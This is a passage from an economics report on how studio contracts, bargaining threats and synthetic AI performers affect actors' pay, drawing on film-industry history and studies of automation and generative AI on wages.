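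The economist Marko Terviö modeled the consequences for a whole industry in *Superstars and Mediocrities* (2009). In his model, employers learn how talented people are only by giving them jobs, and rival employers see the results too. Newcomers cannot promise to stay if they succeed, and cannot afford to pay for the chance. Employers therefore try too few newcomers and keep rehiring people they know to be of middling talent. This makes proven stars scarcer than they need to be, which, on this view, explains some of the rent that modern stars earn.

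### Did the studios really try more newcomers?

Hanssen and Raskovich tested this idea on film credits. Their model assumes that even a capable actor sometimes fails in a part, so one failure doesn't settle whether she is any good. Imagine that one newcomer in five could carry a lead, and that those who could would succeed half the time. After one failure, the chance that an actor is capable falls from one in five to one in nine:

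(½ × ⅕) ÷ (1 − ½ × ⅕) = ⅑

A studio that hires film by film would do better to replace her with a newcomer, whose chance is still one in five, but a studio with years left on her contract and a limited number of promising actors to choose from may do better to try her again. So the model predicts that contract players will get more parts.

They took the credits from the Internet Movie Database and the names of contract players from a trade almanac for 1932 to 1942. Of the actors in their sample, 1,660 signed a studio contract in those years and 5,768 did not. The contract players had about 37 credited film roles each over their careers, and the others about 15. (Elsewhere in the paper, the averages are 36 and 13.)

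Hanssen and Raskovich compared each actor's years under contract with the same actor's other years, because studios may have signed the actors who would have worked most anyway. Actors had about 2.2 more roles a year when they were under contract. The average across the whole sample was 0.9 roles a year.

Hanssen and Raskovich also looked at how many roles actors played before becoming major stars, using an annual poll that asked cinema owners which actors drew the most customers. Stars who had been under contract between 1932 and 1942 had played an average of 31 roles before they first made the poll's top ten, compared with 9.5 for stars born in the 1930s, who started too late for the studio system. Studio-era stars also slowed down after reaching the top ten, from about 4.2 roles a year to 2.3, whereas the later stars' pace hardly changed. Hanssen and Raskovich take this as a sign that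 many of the early roles were tests, which a studio no longer needed once it knew it had a star.

Bogart's career fits the pattern. He made 32 films in about six years under his first Warner contract, including westerns, a horror film and some science fiction. Under his second, he made ten in five years, in a much narrower range. In the published version of their study, Hanssen and Raskovich quote the director Richard Brooks, who recalled that "MGM gave me opportunity after opportunity", while a newcomer in later years might get only one.

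There is strong evidence that contract players made more films, but it is less clear that the studios were mainly looking for talent. Contract players were also convenient, because studios didn't have to negotiate with them before each film. Stars may have later made fewer films because they finally had the power to refuse work. Davis had demanded a limit of four films a year, and Cagney had argued in court that making more than four overexposed him. Actors could have seen the many chances studios gave them as overwork.

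Another problem with the comparison with later stars is that it counts only feature films. By the time actors born in the 1930s were looking for work, they could be tested on television instead. Clint Eastwood, born in 1930, spent years on the series *Rawhide* before he became a film star. The gap between 31 and 9.5 therefore probably overstates how much less testing newcomers got. The comparison also includes only 22 later stars. Hanssen and Raskovich acknowledge that even if the studios did try more people, the theory does not show that they tried the right number.

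Multi-film contracts preserve a little of the old incentive. Sean Connery had few film credits when he signed for five pictures as James Bond, and Marvel has cast little-known actors in superhero films at fairly low pay. But these contracts rarely give an actor a second chance. If the first Bond film had flopped, there would have been no sequel in which to try Connery again.

Owning cinemas also seems to have strengthened the incentive to discover talent. In *Property Rights Theory*, a later draft of the study, Hanssen and Raskovich (2015) find that the studios with cinemas invested the most in discovering talent. An independent cinema can bargain for part of the revenue from a new star, which leaves less for the studio that found her.

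There were other arguments for letting studios own cinemas. Hanssen and Raskovich cite a finding by the economist Ricard Gil that the breakup raised ticket prices. A standard explanation for this kind of effect is that two separate companies each add a profit margin, while a single owner adds only one. Hanssen (2010), in *Vertical Integration during the Hollywood Studio Era*, used cinemas' booking records to show that studios with cinemas were more likely to change the length of a film's run after it opened, which let them pull an unexpected flop sooner. These findings don't excuse the price-fixing, but they suggest that the breakup had drawbacks.

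### Trying out a persona instead

A studio that owned a synthetic performer would keep the whole return from making it popular. If a new persona had the same one in twenty chance as in the last example of adding 40 to each of ten films, the expected gain from trying it would be 20, before the cost of the trial and the software. That is more than a studio could expect from an actor even under the old contracts, so studios would probably try out many personas.

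Human newcomers would probably get fewer chances. A film has only so many good parts, and a part that goes to an unknown actor can't also test a persona that the studio would own for good. An already popular persona would reduce newcomers' chances further. When a studio casts an unknown, it gives up the money it could have made with a proven performer, and it gives up more if that performer doesn't need a star's salary.

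Small parts might disappear as well. In the studio era, 84 percent of the actors who played leads had begun in uncredited roles, so a studio that filled its crowd scenes with synthetic extras would have closed off the usual route to leading roles. That route has since become less important. Of the actors born in the 1930s who played leads, only 27 percent had begun in uncredited roles.

The effect on established stars is harder to predict. They would compete with the personas, but they would also face fewer new human stars, which by Terviö's reasoning would tend to raise their pay. All of this assumes that audiences would take to a synthetic performer as readily as to a person. If they didn't, studios would still need to find new people and would still have the problem of losing them once they were famous.

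### Agencies, studios and cinemas since then

Talent agents came closest to reviving the studio system. After the long contracts ended, the big agencies began to offer producers "packages" of scripts and actors. The largest was MCA, which Wasserman ran. Four days before filming began on *The Young Lions* (1958), an MCA agent told the studio that the film's two stars, Marlon Brando and Montgomery Clift, wanted Dean Martin in place of Tony Randall, and the studio gave in. MCA represented Brando, Clift and Martin, but not Randall.

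In 1962 MCA bought Universal, the studio from which Wasserman had won Stewart's profit share twelve years earlier. This would have put a large roster of actors and a film studio under one owner again. The Justice Department objected on antitrust grounds, and MCA, forced to choose, kept the studio and dissolved the agency. Owning both creates a conflict of interest, because an agent is supposed to get clients as much money as possible and a studio benefits from paying them less. A company that both managed and cast its own synthetic performer would not have this conflict, because it would have no client to represent.

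The Paramount decrees remained in force for decades after they broke up the studio system. On August 7, 2020, a federal court ended them at the Justice Department's request, but kept the bans on block booking and on similar deals with whole cinema chains for two more years. The department had argued that the studios probably could not re-create their cartel, while independent cinema owners opposed the change. The companies the decrees covered can now buy cinemas again, subject to ordinary antitrust law. Film actors' protection from endless contracts did not depend on the decrees, and the ruling de Havilland won in 1944 still stands.

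## How does owning a synthetic substitute change the bargain?

In the running example, the film earns 100 with the star and 60 with the best human replacement, and she could earn 10 elsewhere, so a single studio pays her 25 and keeps 75. Now suppose the studio owns a synthetic performer, and the film would earn 80 after costs with it in the part. We call this a synthetic performer worth 80.

If the talks fail, the studio can now make 80 instead of 60, so a deal with the star has less to add:

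100 − 80 − 10 = 10

Each side gets its fallback plus half of this gain:

- star: 10 + ½ × 10 = 15
- studio: 80 + ½ × 10 = 85

The star still makes the film, which still earns 100, and audiences never see the synthetic performer. But the studio keeps 10 more than before, and all of it comes out of the star's rent, which falls from 15 to 5. Measuring AI's effect on actors by counting lost parts would miss this loss.

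When the synthetic performer is worth between 60 and 90, each extra dollar of its value moves 50 cents from the star to the studio without changing their combined earnings. At 90 there is nothing to gain from hiring her, and above 90 the studio replaces her. If the synthetic performer is worth 95, the studio makes 95 and the star earns 10 in other work, for a total of 105, compared with 100 if they worked together. Replacing her raises the total by 5, all of which goes to the studio.

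In the meantime, the star keeps her part by accepting less pay. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) includes a similar process in its model of automation across a whole economy. As wages fall, firms save less by replacing people and so replace fewer of them, but those who keep their jobs can end up earning little more than the AI would cost.

Most actors have less room to accept lower pay. If an actor would bring the film's earnings to 72, only 12 more than the replacement would, and could earn 10 elsewhere, she loses the part as soon as a synthetic performer is worth more than 62.

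A synthetic performer worth less than 60 normally changes nothing, because the studio would still turn to the human replacement. But the replacement negotiates her fee too, and the synthetic performer might lower it. Suppose the studio's next choice after the replacement was worth 40, and it acquires a synthetic performer worth 50, which becomes its third choice behind the star and the replacement. By the equal-split rule, the replacement would accept 5 less, so the film would earn 65 with her after her fee. The star's pay would then fall from 25 to 22.5.

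### Who owns the synthetic performer?

With two identical studios bidding, the star's pay was 40. The studio that lost her used the human replacement and earned 60.

If both studios own a synthetic performer worth 80, neither will pay more than 20 for the star, so her pay halves. Each studio ends up with 80 instead of 60. Of their combined gain of 40, 20 comes out of the star's pay. The other 20 is new money, because the studio without the star casts its synthetic performer and earns 80 from a film that would have made 60 with the human replacement, who loses the role.

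If only one studio owns a synthetic performer, it will bid at most 20 for the star, while its rival will bid up to 40. The star therefore works for the rival and is paid between 20 and 40. Under the equal-split rule, her fallback is the owner's bid of 20, so she and the rival split a gain of 100 − 60 − 20 = 20, and she gets 30. The rival keeps 70, which is 10 more than before, even though it has acquired nothing, because the other studio now needs the star less.

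The 30 is less certain than the range. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, analyse a seller who faces two buyers, one with more to gain than the other. If the seller telephones them one at a time, the price is the same as if the buyer with less to gain did not exist, so the star would get 25, the amount she could get from the rival alone. If the seller announces prices to both at once, the buyer with less to gain affects the price only when it has at least half as much to gain as the other. Hiring the star at her minimum of 10 would gain the owner 10 and its rival 30, so the owner would not affect the price in this case either.

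Studios might also rent a synthetic performer from a technology company. *Dream machine* reports that Apple has acquired the staff and patents behind Animato, an AI-avatar company, and presents this as a sign that large technology platforms want to own such tools themselves. Suppose copies cost the supplier nothing, and a studio without the star would make 80 before rent with the synthetic performer and 60 with the human replacement. If the supplier and studio split the difference of 20 equally, the supplier gets 10 and the studio keeps 70, so each studio will pay up to 30 for the star. If the supplier could charge nearly the full 20, the studios would be hardly better off than with the human replacement, and the star would get nearly 40 again.

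A supplier that deals with a single studio has a different problem, because the studio wants the synthetic performer only as a threat and never pays any rent. The option to rent raises the studio's fallback to 70 and its take to 80, but the supplier gets nothing. The supplier could instead sell the studio a licence before the talks with the star begin. With the licence already paid for, the studio's fallback would be 80 and its take would be 85 rather than 80, so the licence is worth 5 to it. An equal split of that gain would give the supplier 2.5, even though the synthetic performer would never appear on screen.

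Finally, cheap software might let anyone make a performer worth 80. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence*, new firms keep entering until firms only break even. If film worked this way, new producers would draw away audiences and push down prices until a film with a synthetic lead barely covered its costs. A studio could then charge extra only for what the star added. If audiences would still pay 20 more for her film, studios would bid that 20 for her, and audiences would get most of the remaining value through lower prices.

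This outcome requires real competition. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that firms with market power may keep more of their efficiency gains instead of passing them on to consumers. The studios would still own things newcomers could not copy, such as the rights to Spider-Man, so their profits would not disappear.

| Who owns the synthetic performer | Star | Studio that hires her | Other studio | Anyone else |
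|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 60 | 60 | |
| Both studios | 20 | 80 | 80 | |
| One studio | 30 | 70 | 80 | |
| An outside supplier | 30 | 70 | 70 | Supplier: 10 |
| Anyone can make one | About 20 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Audiences: most of the rest |

### What if the star owns the substitute?

A star could supply the substitute herself, in the form of a digital replica of her face and voice. *Structural Dissolution* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement for experts such as coaches and athletes. They license their knowledge to an AI model that works under their name, keep control of it, and collect royalties whenever someone uses it. This would appeal to an actor because she can make only one film at a time, and her replica could be in another.

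Suppose the replica is worth 80, like the synthetic performer, and two studios are bidding. One studio pays her 30 to perform, and the other pays her 10 to license her replica. She earns 40 in total, the same as before she had a replica. Each studio knows it can license the replica if it loses her, so it offers her less to perform in person, and the reduction cancels out the licence fee.

She comes out ahead if she can charge more than 10 for the replica, and would do better to keep it off the market if the fee is below 10. At a fee close to 20, she would get almost 40 for performing and almost 60 in total. She could also license the replica for work that does not compete with her films, such as advertisements. If an advertiser would gain 20 by using her replica instead of another face, an equal split would add 10 to her income and take none of her time. Some stars already use synthetic images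 of themselves. Madonna and Will Smith appeared in AI videos made by the company Higgsfield in early 2026, according to *Dream machine*.

A replica gives the star no protection if the studios already own synthetic performers that are just as good. The replica would then add nothing to either film, so the studios would have no reason to pay for it.

### Building a synthetic performer only as a threat

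So far the synthetic performer has cost nothing to create. Suppose developing one costs 6. With one studio and one star, the studio still gains 4, because the synthetic performer cuts the star's pay by 10. But the studio and the star together are 6 worse off, because the film is the same and the money has gone into a performer who doesn't appear in it. A studio would spend up to 10 on a synthetic performer for a single film, and more if the same one could weaken other actors' positions in later negotiations.

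Firms can use human workers for the same purpose. Stole and Zwiebel (1993), in *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts*, give the example of a firm that produces 6 with one employee and 7 with two, when each could earn 2 elsewhere. The second employee adds only 1, so hiring him is wasteful. But if the firm has only one employee, he can threaten to stop production. He and the firm then equally split the 4 that remains after his outside pay, which leaves him with 4 and the firm with 2. If the firm has two employees, neither can do much damage by leaving, and each settles for about 2.33. The firm also keeps about 2.33, more than it would with one employee, so it hires the second mainly to hold down the first one's pay. Stole and Zwiebel also find that firms may choose a less efficient technology if it weakens their employees' position enough.

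With two studios, some of the spending is useful. The first studio to develop a synthetic performer raises its take from 60 to 80 by making a film that earns 20 more, which exceeds the development cost of 6. If the second studio also develops one, its take rises from 70 to 80, but only because the star's pay falls from 30 to 20. One studio still hires her and the other still uses a synthetic performer, so the second synthetic performer goes unused and the 6 spent on it is a loss to society.

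*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies this kind of waste in general. In its model, two sides claim the same land, and each divides its effort between producing goods and acquiring weapons. They settle without fighting, but weapons improve a side's terms, so both arm. When the two sides are alike, both do worse under rules of division that respond more strongly to threats. The worst of the three rules compared was the one in the film example, equal division of the gain over the fallbacks.

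A studio has the strongest reason to develop a synthetic performer as a threat when the star bargains well. If the star could get two thirds of the gain from a deal instead of half, a synthetic performer worth 80 would cut her pay from 30 to about 17. If she could get only a third, it would cut her pay from 20 to about 13, saving the studio half as much. A levy on using synthetic performers would weaken the threat even if no studio ever paid it.

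### Does the result depend on the bargaining rule?

The results so far assume that the talks might break down. In the other version of the 1986 model by Binmore and colleagues, where impatience is the only pressure to settle, a fallback changes the bargain only if it is worth more than its holder would otherwise get. Economists call this the *outside-option principle*. A threat to leave for a worse fallback is not credible, because carrying it out would hurt the person who made it.

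The 1989 work by Binmore and colleagues distinguishes choosing to walk out from a breakdown that an outside event forces on both sides. If the two sides mainly fear a forced breakdown, they divide what a deal would add beyond what they would each get after that breakdown. Even then, what either side could get by walking out sets only a minimum for what it gets from the deal.

Under this principle, a single studio whose only fallback is the human replacement insists on 60, more than its even share of 50, and the star gets 40. If the studio owns a synthetic performer worth 80, it insists on 80 and the star gets 20.

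| What the synthetic performer is worth | Star's pay if talks may break down | Star's pay under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or less | 25 | 40 |
| 70 | 20 | 30 |
| 80 | 15 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| More than 90 | Replaced | Replaced |

Under the outside-option principle, the star earns more, but her pay falls twice as fast. Each extra dollar the synthetic performer is worth lowers her pay by a full dollar, because the studio's fallback is already better than an even split. She would keep an even split only if neither the human replacement nor the synthetic performer were worth more than 50.

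Economists have mostly used the principle to explain why fallbacks matter little in ordinary jobs. Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, argue that once an employer has found a suitable worker, neither wants to start searching again, so neither can credibly threaten to leave. Pay then depends mostly on which of them suffers more from delay. This is one possible reason Austrian wages barely responded to more generous unemployment benefits.

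In Hall and Milgrom's model, the job also has some chance of disappearing in each round of talks. If it were certain to disappear after one rejected offer, fallbacks would matter as much as they do in the standard Nash model. A film job can easily disappear, so the star's pay probably lies between the figures in the two columns, and it decreases in both.

When a bargainer can walk out can also matter. Binmore and colleagues assume that a bargainer can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer from the other side, which gives the other side a last chance to save the deal. They also describe a model by Avner Shaked of quick deals over the telephone, in which a bargainer can hang up as soon as the other side refuses an offer. This model has several possible outcomes, and the other side believes a threat that an offer is final in only some of them. A studio with a synthetic performer ready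 to start work might more easily make such a threat believable.

### Would the studio carry out the threat if audiences might object?

The studio's fallback is what it expects to earn with the synthetic performer, allowing for the risk that audiences stay away. Suppose the film would earn 80 if audiences accepted the casting and 30 if they objected. If the chance of objection is one in five, the film would earn 70 on average with the synthetic performer, and the star's pay with one studio rises from 15 to 20. If the chance is two in five, the average is 60, no better than with the human replacement, and the star gets her full 25 again. A studio would also have to consider any damage to its other films.

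The studio and the star may disagree about these chances. If the studio expects to earn 80 without her, it will pay at most 20. A star who thinks audiences would object might hold out for 25, expecting the studio to give in. The talks could then fail even though both would have preferred a deal at 15 to no deal. Some stars doubt that the technology can replace them easily. *Dream machine* cites a 2025 interview in which George Clooney said AI actors would run into the same problem Hollywood already has, which is that it isn't easy to make a star.

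Studios may also bluff. Binmore and colleagues explain that in models where one side knows something the other does not, someone in a weak position may copy the behaviour of someone in a strong one. Those in a strong position then need to do something too expensive for a bluffer to copy. A studio could do this by releasing a film with a synthetic lead, since it would lose money if the audience stayed away. If the film were a hit, other stars would have to take the threat more seriously, and their pay could fall even if none of them lost a part.

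### Why would a library of synthetic performers weaken a strike?

In a strike, actors stop work until the employers offer better terms. Neither side usually plans to part for good, so the outcome depends on what each can earn while the dispute lasts. In Hall and Milgrom's example, General Motors builds up a stock of cars before a possible strike and the car workers' union builds up a strike fund, so that each can hold out longer.

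Studios can prepare for a strike by finishing films in advance, but those films eventually run out. With a library of synthetic performers, studios could keep making some new ones. This could affect the settlement even if the strike ended before they had made any, because both sides look ahead to what would happen if they failed to agree. In *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats*, Cramton and Tracy (1994) model strikes whose costs change over time. With a three-year contract, a 10 percent interest rate and strike costs that change after 30 days, conditions after the change get 97 percent of the weight in a settlement reached at the outset.

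Suppose that a studio makes 10 a week before paying its actors, and that striking actors get 1 a week from temporary jobs and strike funds. Finished films bring the studio 8 a week for the first month of a strike, and then its income drops to 2. If the two sides split equally what a settlement would add, the actors would get 1.5 a week based on the first month alone and 4.5 based on the later period alone. Weighting the two periods as Cramton and Tracy do puts the settlement at about 4.4. If a library of synthetic performers kept the studio's later income at 6, the settlement would fall to about 2.5.

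Strikes might also become shorter. In Cramton and Tracy's main simulation, a strike costs 25 percent of what the workforce would normally produce, and the average strike lasts 32 days. If the cost falls to 5 percent after the first 30 days, as it might when a firm has hired and trained replacement workers, the average length falls to 7 days. A short strike could therefore be a sign that the actors had little bargaining power.

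Hall and Milgrom's reasoning also suggests that protecting strikers from permanent replacement may not be enough to protect their pay. They predict that a law making it more expensive for General Motors to dismiss its strikers would not change the wage, because the company never seriously considers dismissing them. Similarly, guaranteeing that actors would get their jobs back would do little for their pay if studios could use synthetic performers throughout the strike.

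Actors have more control over their own replicas than over wholly synthetic performers. According to SAG-AFTRA, a producer would need a performer's consent to use her replica during a strike. The union's 2025 video game contract also lets performers suspend their consent to creating new AI material while on strike, as reported in PC Gamer's *The videogame voice actors' strike officially ends as performers ratify agreement*. A studio that used a wholly synthetic performer would not need any individual actor's consent, so actors could not stop it by withdrawing theirs.

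## Do workers in other industries lose pay when machines can replace them?

Synthetic performers are too new for there to be good data on how they affect actors' pay. But machines have been replacing factory and office workers for decades, so economists can test parts of the bargaining argument on those workers. If the argument is right, some workers will lose well-paid jobs to machines, and others will keep their jobs but earn less because their employer could replace them with machines. The evidence for the first effect is much better than for the second.

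### Why firms automate well-paid jobs first

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, start from the fact that some jobs pay rents, the part of a worker's wage above what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a factory employs two equally skilled workers who could each earn $20 an hour in other jobs. It pays one $20 and the other $27, perhaps because of a union contract. A machine that could do either job costs $24 an hour. The factory replaces the $27 worker, saving $3 an hour, and keeps the $20 worker because the machine would cost more.

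The replaced worker takes a job at $20 an hour and loses $7 an hour, while the factory gains only $3. The $4 difference is waste, because the machine uses up $24 of resources to free a worker who produces only $20 elsewhere. The factory buys the machine only because it was paying her a rent, meaning a wage above what she could earn elsewhere.

This waste would not occur in the film example, because the star can keep her part by accepting less pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that something like a union contract, a licensing rule or a norm about fair pay prevents such a deal. Many actors in small parts can't offer to work for less because they are already at or near a union minimum. A studio might therefore replace them even when they would have accepted less than the software costs.

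### What happened to American pay

To measure these losses in the United States between 1980 and 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race or ethnicity, and whether people were born in the country. To estimate what share of each group's tasks firms had automated, they worked out how much robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery had reduced labour's share of income in each of 49 industries. They then assigned those declines to the groups that had done most of each industry's routine work in 1980. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

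When a group of workers lost an extra 10 percent of its tasks, its average pay fell by about 20 percent relative to other groups. Most of this fall could have happened without any rents, because firms needed less of the group's work. To isolate the rents, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared workers within each group. The lowest-paid probably earned no rents, so only the fall in demand would affect their pay. If automation also removed the jobs that paid rents, pay should have fallen further among better-paid workers, and it did, especially between about the 70th and 95th percentiles. Lost rents accounted for roughly a fifth of the total fall in pay.

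They also checked which jobs people had moved out of. Workers seldom quit a job that pays a rent, a premium over what they could earn elsewhere, and they take a large pay cut if they lose it. The groups most exposed to automation had moved out of jobs with these features. The estimates imply that the premium in the lost jobs was 19 to 45 percent, with a central figure of 35 percent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 percent of the rise in pay inequality between groups since 1980 to automation, including 10 percentage points from lost rents. They estimate that automation's cost savings raised productivity by 3 percent over the period, but that moving workers out of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of this gain. Automation raised average real wages by only 0.5 percent, but would have raised them by about 4.5 percent without the loss of rents.

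The productivity result is the least certain of these. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that every kind of automation cut the cost of a task by 30 percent, a figure that comes from industrial robots. If the true saving were 60 percent, the gain would be about twice as large, and the lost rents would cancel only about half as large a share of it. The inequality result depends less on that number, but it does depend on the assumption that firms automated only routine tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo also don't count high pay for specialised skills as rent, so their estimates leave out most of what a film star earns above her fallback.

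The model can't be used to test whether the threat of automation alone lowers pay, because it fixes the rent that each job pays. Workers in it lose a rent only by losing the job. The two methods together offer a rough check. The comparison of pay within groups would pick up pay cuts for people who kept their jobs, while the study of job moves would not. If threats had cut pay a lot, the within-group comparison should have produced a much larger estimate of lost rent. Its estimate was 28 to 37 percent, well inside the range from the study of job moves. This suggests that threats did not lower routine workers' pay much in those years, though that range is too wide to rule out a moderate effect.

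### Can the threat alone hold down wages?

In theory, they can. *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2019) models a firm that negotiates pay with a job applicant. If the firm fails to hire, it can install a robot when the cost turns out to be low enough, whereas in the usual models the position stays empty. The robot option makes an unfilled position worth more, which improves the firm's fallback, just as a synthetic performer improves a studio's.

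The threat of automation holds wages down most in a boom. Workers produce more, which pushes wages up, but robots produce more too, so the firm's fallback improves and wages rise less than they would without the threat. The threat also helps workers by making unfilled positions worth more to firms, which then create more of them.

Leduc and Liu fitted the model to US data from 1964 to 2018. In the published version, *Automation, Bargaining Power* (2024), they conclude that the threat of automation helps explain why wages move so little over the business cycle compared with unemployment and job openings. This evidence is indirect, because nobody observed an employer using the threat. Hall and Milgrom gave nearly the opposite explanation for the same sluggish wages, arguing that fallbacks have little influence on pay. National data on wages and unemployment can't easily show which explanation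 is right.

Two studies have tested more directly whether the threat of automation affects pay, and their findings on unions differ. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, compared American workers' pay with an index of how easily machines could do their jobs. He found that the possibility of automation lowers pay even where firms have not adopted the technology, and more so in heavily unionised labour markets. It also reduces the extra pay that workers get for experience.

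*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) studied German manufacturing from 1998 to 2018. It measured the threat of automation by the spread of robots in each district's industries. Robots increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker, but had no statistically significant effect on the average pay of routine workers or other manufacturing workers.

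Both findings about unions are plausible, because a union can win its members a rent, which gives them more to lose, and can also help them defend it. But the two studies conflict and there was no clear effect on German wages, so the case for a large threat effect was weak before generative AI.

### Has generative AI lowered pay?

Chatbots provide a new test because within a few years they threatened many office jobs that earlier machines couldn't do. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares American occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It covers industries such as finance, information and professional services, and ranks jobs by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up.

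By 2025, median hourly pay in highly exposed jobs (the 90th percentile of exposure) had fallen by about 5 percent relative to pay in jobs with little exposure (the 10th percentile). Employment showed no detectable change. Pay for new positions fell further, by about 11 percent by mid-2026, although that figure relies partly on modelled wages. Advertised pay, which employers state themselves, fell by about 9 percent.

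The bargaining argument predicts falling pay and steady employment when a machine is good enough to threaten workers but not to replace them. The study also found signs that workers' alternatives to their current jobs had got worse. The rate at which people in exposed jobs moved straight to another employer fell by more than a quarter, and their decisions to leave depended less on what their employer paid. They were no more likely to end up out of work for long. Their position looks like that of the film star in the running example, whose rival bidders lose interest when both studios own synthetic performers.

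Azar and colleagues say they can't tell why pay fell. Employers may have needed less of the exposed work or become choosier about whom they hired, without anyone raising the threat of AI in a pay negotiation. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When they dropped the weights that make exposed and unexposed occupations more comparable, the estimated fall in median pay shrank to about a quarter of its original size.

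*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found a different pattern in monthly payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American employees until June 2026. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Young recruits' starting pay was not clearly related to exposure. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, so employers could have cut those without affecting these results.

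The larger change was in who got hired. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Experienced workers showed no similar gap.

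Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and when they allowed for this, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs fell from 18 percentage points to 9. A large government survey shows a much smaller gap than the payroll data over the period both cover. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates a drop in young people's hiring that could easily be due to chance.

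Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish workers' chatbot use to official records and found effects on earnings and hours very close to zero (cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, 2026). This is good evidence that using a chatbot did not change people's own pay. It is weaker evidence about the threat of replacement, which could lower pay across a whole occupation, for users and non-users alike. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, found that people with more exposure to AI earn slightly more. But exposure is higher in well-paid jobs that require a lot of education, so this doesn't necessarily mean that AI raised anybody's pay.

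The measured loss for workers who have kept their jobs ranges from nothing to a few percent. That is far less than the star's fall from 25 to 15 in the running example, but most of these workers had much smaller rents to lose.

### When software learns from the best workers

A customer-support agent's job is more like an actor's than a welder's is, because it consists largely of words that a company can record and copy. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant was trained on past customer conversations, including those of the best agents, and suggested what to say next.

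With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents improved the most. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds the same pattern in the research on generative AI. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. In effect, the company had taken some of what its best agents knew and given it to the others.

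Suppose the best agent resolves 3 problems an hour and a newcomer resolves 2. With the assistant, the newcomer resolves 2.6, partly by learning from the best agent. The best agent still resolves 3, but her lead has shrunk from 1 problem an hour to 0.4. The most her employer would pay above a newcomer's wage to keep her shrinks in proportion.

Whether the newcomer gets a raise depends on who else has the software. If only this company has it, a newcomer who leaves goes back to resolving 2 problems an hour, so her fallback is no better and the company can keep much of the gain. If every employer can buy the same assistant, they may bid up newcomers' pay, although more people can now do the job well. The study did not measure the effect on wages. It does raise the question of whether workers should be paid for the data they provide, since the most skilled may contribute a lot to the software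 and get little help from it.

If the software improves until it can do the whole job, its price becomes the main limit on pay. In Jackson and Kanik's model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the wages of workers whom AI can replace fall with the price of AI, no matter how many of them have lost their jobs. A monopoly supplier of AI would slow the fall in wages by charging more. The star in the running example benefits similarly when studios have to rent a synthetic performer at a high price.

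Experience may protect some workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can learn from books and written procedures, and complements knowledge they gain through practice. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in jobs that depend more on practice. But the customer-support study shows that this protection can wear off. Calming an angry customer is also a skill learned through practice, and software could learn some of it because the company had kept the conversations. A repair technician who works alone leaves much less for software to learn from than a screen actor, whose work is almost entirely available to it as recordings.

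Like stars, skilled workers in other industries can therefore earn a rent from a scarce skill and produce work that a machine can partly copy. But most of them aren't famous. Customers don't ask for a particular support agent, so a company loses no business when it spreads her methods among her colleagues. Nobody would recognise her in the result either, so she can't license it or refuse its use, as a star can with a digital replica.

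Fame also helps a star get outside offers, because every studio can see how her films did. A support agent's results may be known only to her employer, which makes it harder for rivals to bid for her even without AI. Some well-known coaches, teachers and trial lawyers fall in between, since their clients pay partly for the name.

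## Why do a few performers earn so much, and would synthetic performers change that?

A film star can earn hundreds of times as much as another capable actor, while a support agent who solves three problems an hour when her colleagues solve two might earn only somewhat more than they do. Economists have two main explanations for the large gaps among performers, one based on talent and the other on audiences' wish to follow the same people. These explanations lead to different predictions about synthetic performers.

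### When one performance can serve everyone

Sherwin Rosen published the talent explanation in 1981. Suppose two singers tour halls that hold 500 people. Listeners will pay up to $10 to hear the better one and $9 to hear the other. Both fill their halls, so they earn $5,000 and $4,500 a night.

Now suppose both can sell recordings to a million people, and each extra copy costs nothing. Every listener wants one recording and values it as much as a concert. The second singer can cut her price almost to zero, leaving each listener about $9 better off. The better singer can therefore charge just under $1 and still sell to everyone. She earns nearly $1 million and her rival earns nothing, though each listener still values her recording only $1 more.

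The same multiplication can explain why a star adds 40 to a film in the running example. She would add that much if 20 million people each valued her presence at $2.

Recording doesn't always make the better performer richer. In this example her price falls from $10 to $1, so she gains only if her audience grows more than tenfold. Lex Borghans and Loek Groot raised this problem, and the economist Moshe Adler illustrates it in *Stardom and Talent* (2005) with two customers and two artists, whose work is worth $2 and $1. Before their work can be copied, each artist sells to one customer at full price. Afterwards the better artist sells to both, but competition holds her price to $1, so she still earns $2 while the other artist earns nothing.

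In Rosen's theory, if two singers are equally good, neither can charge more than it costs to make the recording. One of them might still serve the whole market, but she would earn little. If a star worth $10 to listeners earns $1 million, a synthetic singer worth $9.90 to them would cut her earnings to about $100,000, and one worth $10 would cut them to zero.

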